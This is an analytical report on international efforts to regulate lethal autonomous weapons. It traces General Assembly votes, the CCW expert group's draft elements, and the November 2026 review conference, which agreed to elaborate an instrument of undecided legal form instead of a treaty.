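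On the other hand, a single process might not have won enough support. States created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, but five governments, including Russia and the United States, opposed even informal talks on military AI. The five might not have cooperated with the Dialogue if it had covered military uses. This is plausible, but the drafts do not show that any of them demanded that military uses be excluded.

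Governing military AI also requires different expertise, because rules on targeting have to apply humanitarian law and negotiators need people who understand military operations. Geneva has diplomats with a decade of experience in the autonomous weapons talks, and Bruun and colleagues suggest this was one reason to hold the exchanges there. An independent scientific panel would probably have little access to classified systems.

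Another reason for separation is that specialized groups already have mandates, and Russia argued in 2023 that new discussions should not duplicate their work. Several states also told Guterres that rules on military AI should not impede peaceful uses, especially in developing countries. A government may not want its access to AI for hospitals to depend on an arms control dispute.

These arguments are better reasons for separate negotiations than for separate research. Governments can negotiate targeting rules and child safety separately, but scientists studying a model's faults have less reason to stop when an army buys it. States could let the Panel study how civilian models reach armed forces without asking it to propose military rules. They would first have to relax the limit in resolution 79/325. They can reconsider the Panel's terms when they review the Global Digital Compact in the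 Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

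## What did governments do about the 2026 deadline?

Governments missed the deadline. When the November 2026 conference in Geneva ended, they had not even agreed to begin negotiating a treaty. In the three years after Guterres set the deadline, large majorities in the General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons that went a little further each year. During the same period, the expert group in the CCW, where any party could block a decision, drafted parts of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

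### The General Assembly votes

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, five months after Guterres published the New Agenda for Peace. Austria led the work on that resolution and the next two.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
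| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee draft, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In 2023 states asked Guterres for a report, and in 2024 they scheduled the New York consultations. In 2025 they urged the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to later negotiations. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the October 2026 draft called on the parties to start negotiating one.

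The majority hardly changed after 2024, but the United States and Israel, which had not voted against the first two resolutions, opposed the 2025 resolution and the 2026 draft. China abstained in October 2026. The states that wanted negotiations therefore had the votes they needed in New York, but not the support of several military powers whose weapons a treaty would have to cover.

The 73 replies Guterres received for his 2024 report had already shown that governments could agree with much of what he said and still not want a treaty. Japan told him that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that worked without any human involvement, and that nobody should use a weapon that could not comply with humanitarian law. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and wanted the work to stay in the CCW.

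日本時事新聞 defends this position by arguing that a treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would restrict Japan but not its neighbors. This is a reasonable objection to limits on weapons Japan might want, such as automated air defenses, but a less convincing one to a ban on weapons Japan says it will not build.

The May 2025 consultations included states outside the CCW, which about a third of UN members have not joined. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, explained its mandate to them, calling it a "carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The meeting widened the discussion beyond humanitarian law but did not start rival negotiations.

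### How the expert group wrote its text

CCW parties agreed on the expert group's mandate in November 2023, four months after Guterres named his deadline. They asked the group for elements of an instrument, not a complete one, and wanted its report in time for the review conference in November 2026. This timetable was hardly compatible with Guterres's deadline, since even if everything had gone to plan, states would have had about six weeks left to negotiate and conclude a treaty.

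The group met for 30 days over the three years. At its second session in 2024, In den Bosch introduced a draft, which delegations revised from then on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Their statement called it a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

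The CCW parties could have responded at their annual meeting that November, but they skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5*.

According to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Belgium warned in March 2026, as the final session approached, against a "consensus spree" in which delegations would reach agreement by deleting whatever anyone disliked. Delegations adopted the group's report on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said that a few delegations had introduced many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. It did not name those delegations, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

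### What the experts agreed on

The agreed text describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and can cause death. It keeps both disputed words, "identify" and "lethal", each of which some states had insisted on.

The description excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and when to strike it. It would normally exclude a missile fired at a particular tank. It would probably cover the radar-hunting munition discussed earlier, because the operator chooses a type of target and an area but not the individual radar.

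Governments had also disagreed about whether existing law already requires human control. The experts agreed that control and human judgment are necessary to ensure compliance with the law. Russia accepted that human control is important but said each state should decide what form it takes. The agreed wording is compatible with that view because it sets no minimum level of control that every weapon must meet.

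The text does list measures that armies should take. They should use the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Where feasible, they should be able to stop or disable a weapon. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily.

The final report omitted several other safeguards. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorize major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland noted the omission of legal reviews after a weapon has been modified, ethical considerations, and the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Participants in informal talks in January 2026 had already complained that language on those three qualities was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol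 14 no 1*. Ireland said that the chair's draft of 5 June had recognized them, but the final report did not.

The loss of predictability matters most for what Guterres wanted, because he and the president of the Red Cross had called in October 2023 for a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects. Some of the idea remains, as In den Bosch said the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. But this requirement is a condition for using weapons carefully and does not ban a whole class of them.

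Delegations also disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said the report followed it, while Cuba regretted its absence and Brazil said the group had diluted the prohibitions. The ICRC (2026) had defended the prohibitions in the July draft, including one on using certain autonomous weapons. After the group finished, the ICRC told delegates that the final report mostly recalled general principles of humanitarian law. The report did keep the two-tier structure, as France and Spain said, but prohibitions that repeat existing law add little to that law.

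### Where states stood before the conference

At the September preparatory meeting, 12 of the 26 states that spoke on autonomous weapons clearly asked for negotiations. By August, more than 70 states, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). By the middle of the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Because the August figure counts states ready to negotiate on a particular text and the November figure counts supporters of a binding instrument, the difference between them does not show how many governments changed their minds.

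Others were more cautious:

- Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, and it wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".
- The United States wanted a mandate of several years, more meeting time and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons.
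- India wanted time for further deliberation and opposed "stigmatization" of new technology.
- Singapore said that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out.

Britain, France and Germany all wanted a new mandate, but they did not press equally hard for a treaty. Britain emphasized broad support and preserving the consensus. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, though it was prepared to work on something else that everyone could accept. Germany asked for work on a "meaningful instrument". France and Germany had also circulated a paper of options with Belgium and Singapore.

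Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, wanted a mandate bold enough to make progress but balanced enough to win broad support. Panama said that if states would not negotiate, they should cut the group's meetings to five days at most.

### The November 2026 conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. The formal proposals differed on what the experts should produce, how quickly, and how many days they would need.

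| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
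| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

In its paper of 4 November, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The five-year mandate it proposed would have ended with a report to the next review conference, in 2031.

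The US argument has some merit, since military software can change faster than a treaty. But that is a stronger reason to keep technical details out of a treaty than to reject a binding ban on particular uses, such as letting a machine hunt people. Switzerland had suggested in September that states could combine binding and non-binding parts, which would let them update technical guidance without reopening the prohibitions.

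In their paper of 13 November, the seven states that wanted a protocol answered a different objection, that the experts had left too much unresolved. They said states should settle the remaining points during negotiations rather than discuss them all over again. That would have moved the disagreements into a process with a clear goal, though under the consensus rule a single party could still have blocked the result.

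Talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Conference president Julien Thöni told AFP that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate" instead (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

The parties endorsed the experts' elements and told the experts to use them to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts will also consider whether humanitarian law needs further development. In their 2028 report, they must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, one state could block a recommendation for a protocol.

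Still, the new mandate goes further than the last one, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself rather than collect elements for it. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and their chair will report on progress to the annual meeting of parties on 10–12 November. The conference also agreed to add one full-time staff member to the CCW's small support unit.

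According to 日本時事新聞, the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the introductory part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The conference document does not identify the states that objected. Given these disagreements, any decision on autonomous weapons was a modest achievement.

Thöni described the result as an agreement to start work on an international instrument. He expected the next two years to clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it thought the overwhelming support for negotiations sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing".

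Thöni and the campaigners judged the decision by different standards. It was a step forward from the previous mandate, but a failure when measured against Guterres's request for a treaty by the end of the year, because states did not commit to a treaty at any date.

### How much did Guterres's deadline matter?

The best evidence that the 2026 deadline mattered is how soon governments acted after Guterres's July 2023 brief. Within five months, CCW parties had asked their experts for elements of an instrument, and the General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. In that resolution, the Assembly also asked Guterres to write the 2024 report, in which he repeated his call.

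Pressure for a treaty predated the deadline. Campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, five years before Guterres called for a ban. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding instrument in 2018, and the Red Cross recommended new binding rules in 2021. These governments and organizations would probably have continued without him. The CCW also holds a review conference every five years, and the next was already due in 2026, so governments would have had an occasion for a decision that year without his deadline.

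Of the 26 states that spoke at the September 2026 meeting, Austria, Panama and Cuba referred to Guterres's joint appeal with the president of the Red Cross, but none mentioned the 2026 deadline. This is limited evidence, because by September there was no realistic chance of meeting the deadline and diplomats had little reason to mention it. In November, however, even the seven states with the most ambitious proposal asked for a draft protocol in 2027.

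The deadline seems to have been most useful to governments and campaigners that already wanted a treaty, since they could cite a date backed by the head of the UN. There is little sign that it persuaded anyone else. Russia opposed new restrictions throughout, and the United States began voting against the General Assembly's resolutions two years after Guterres set the date.
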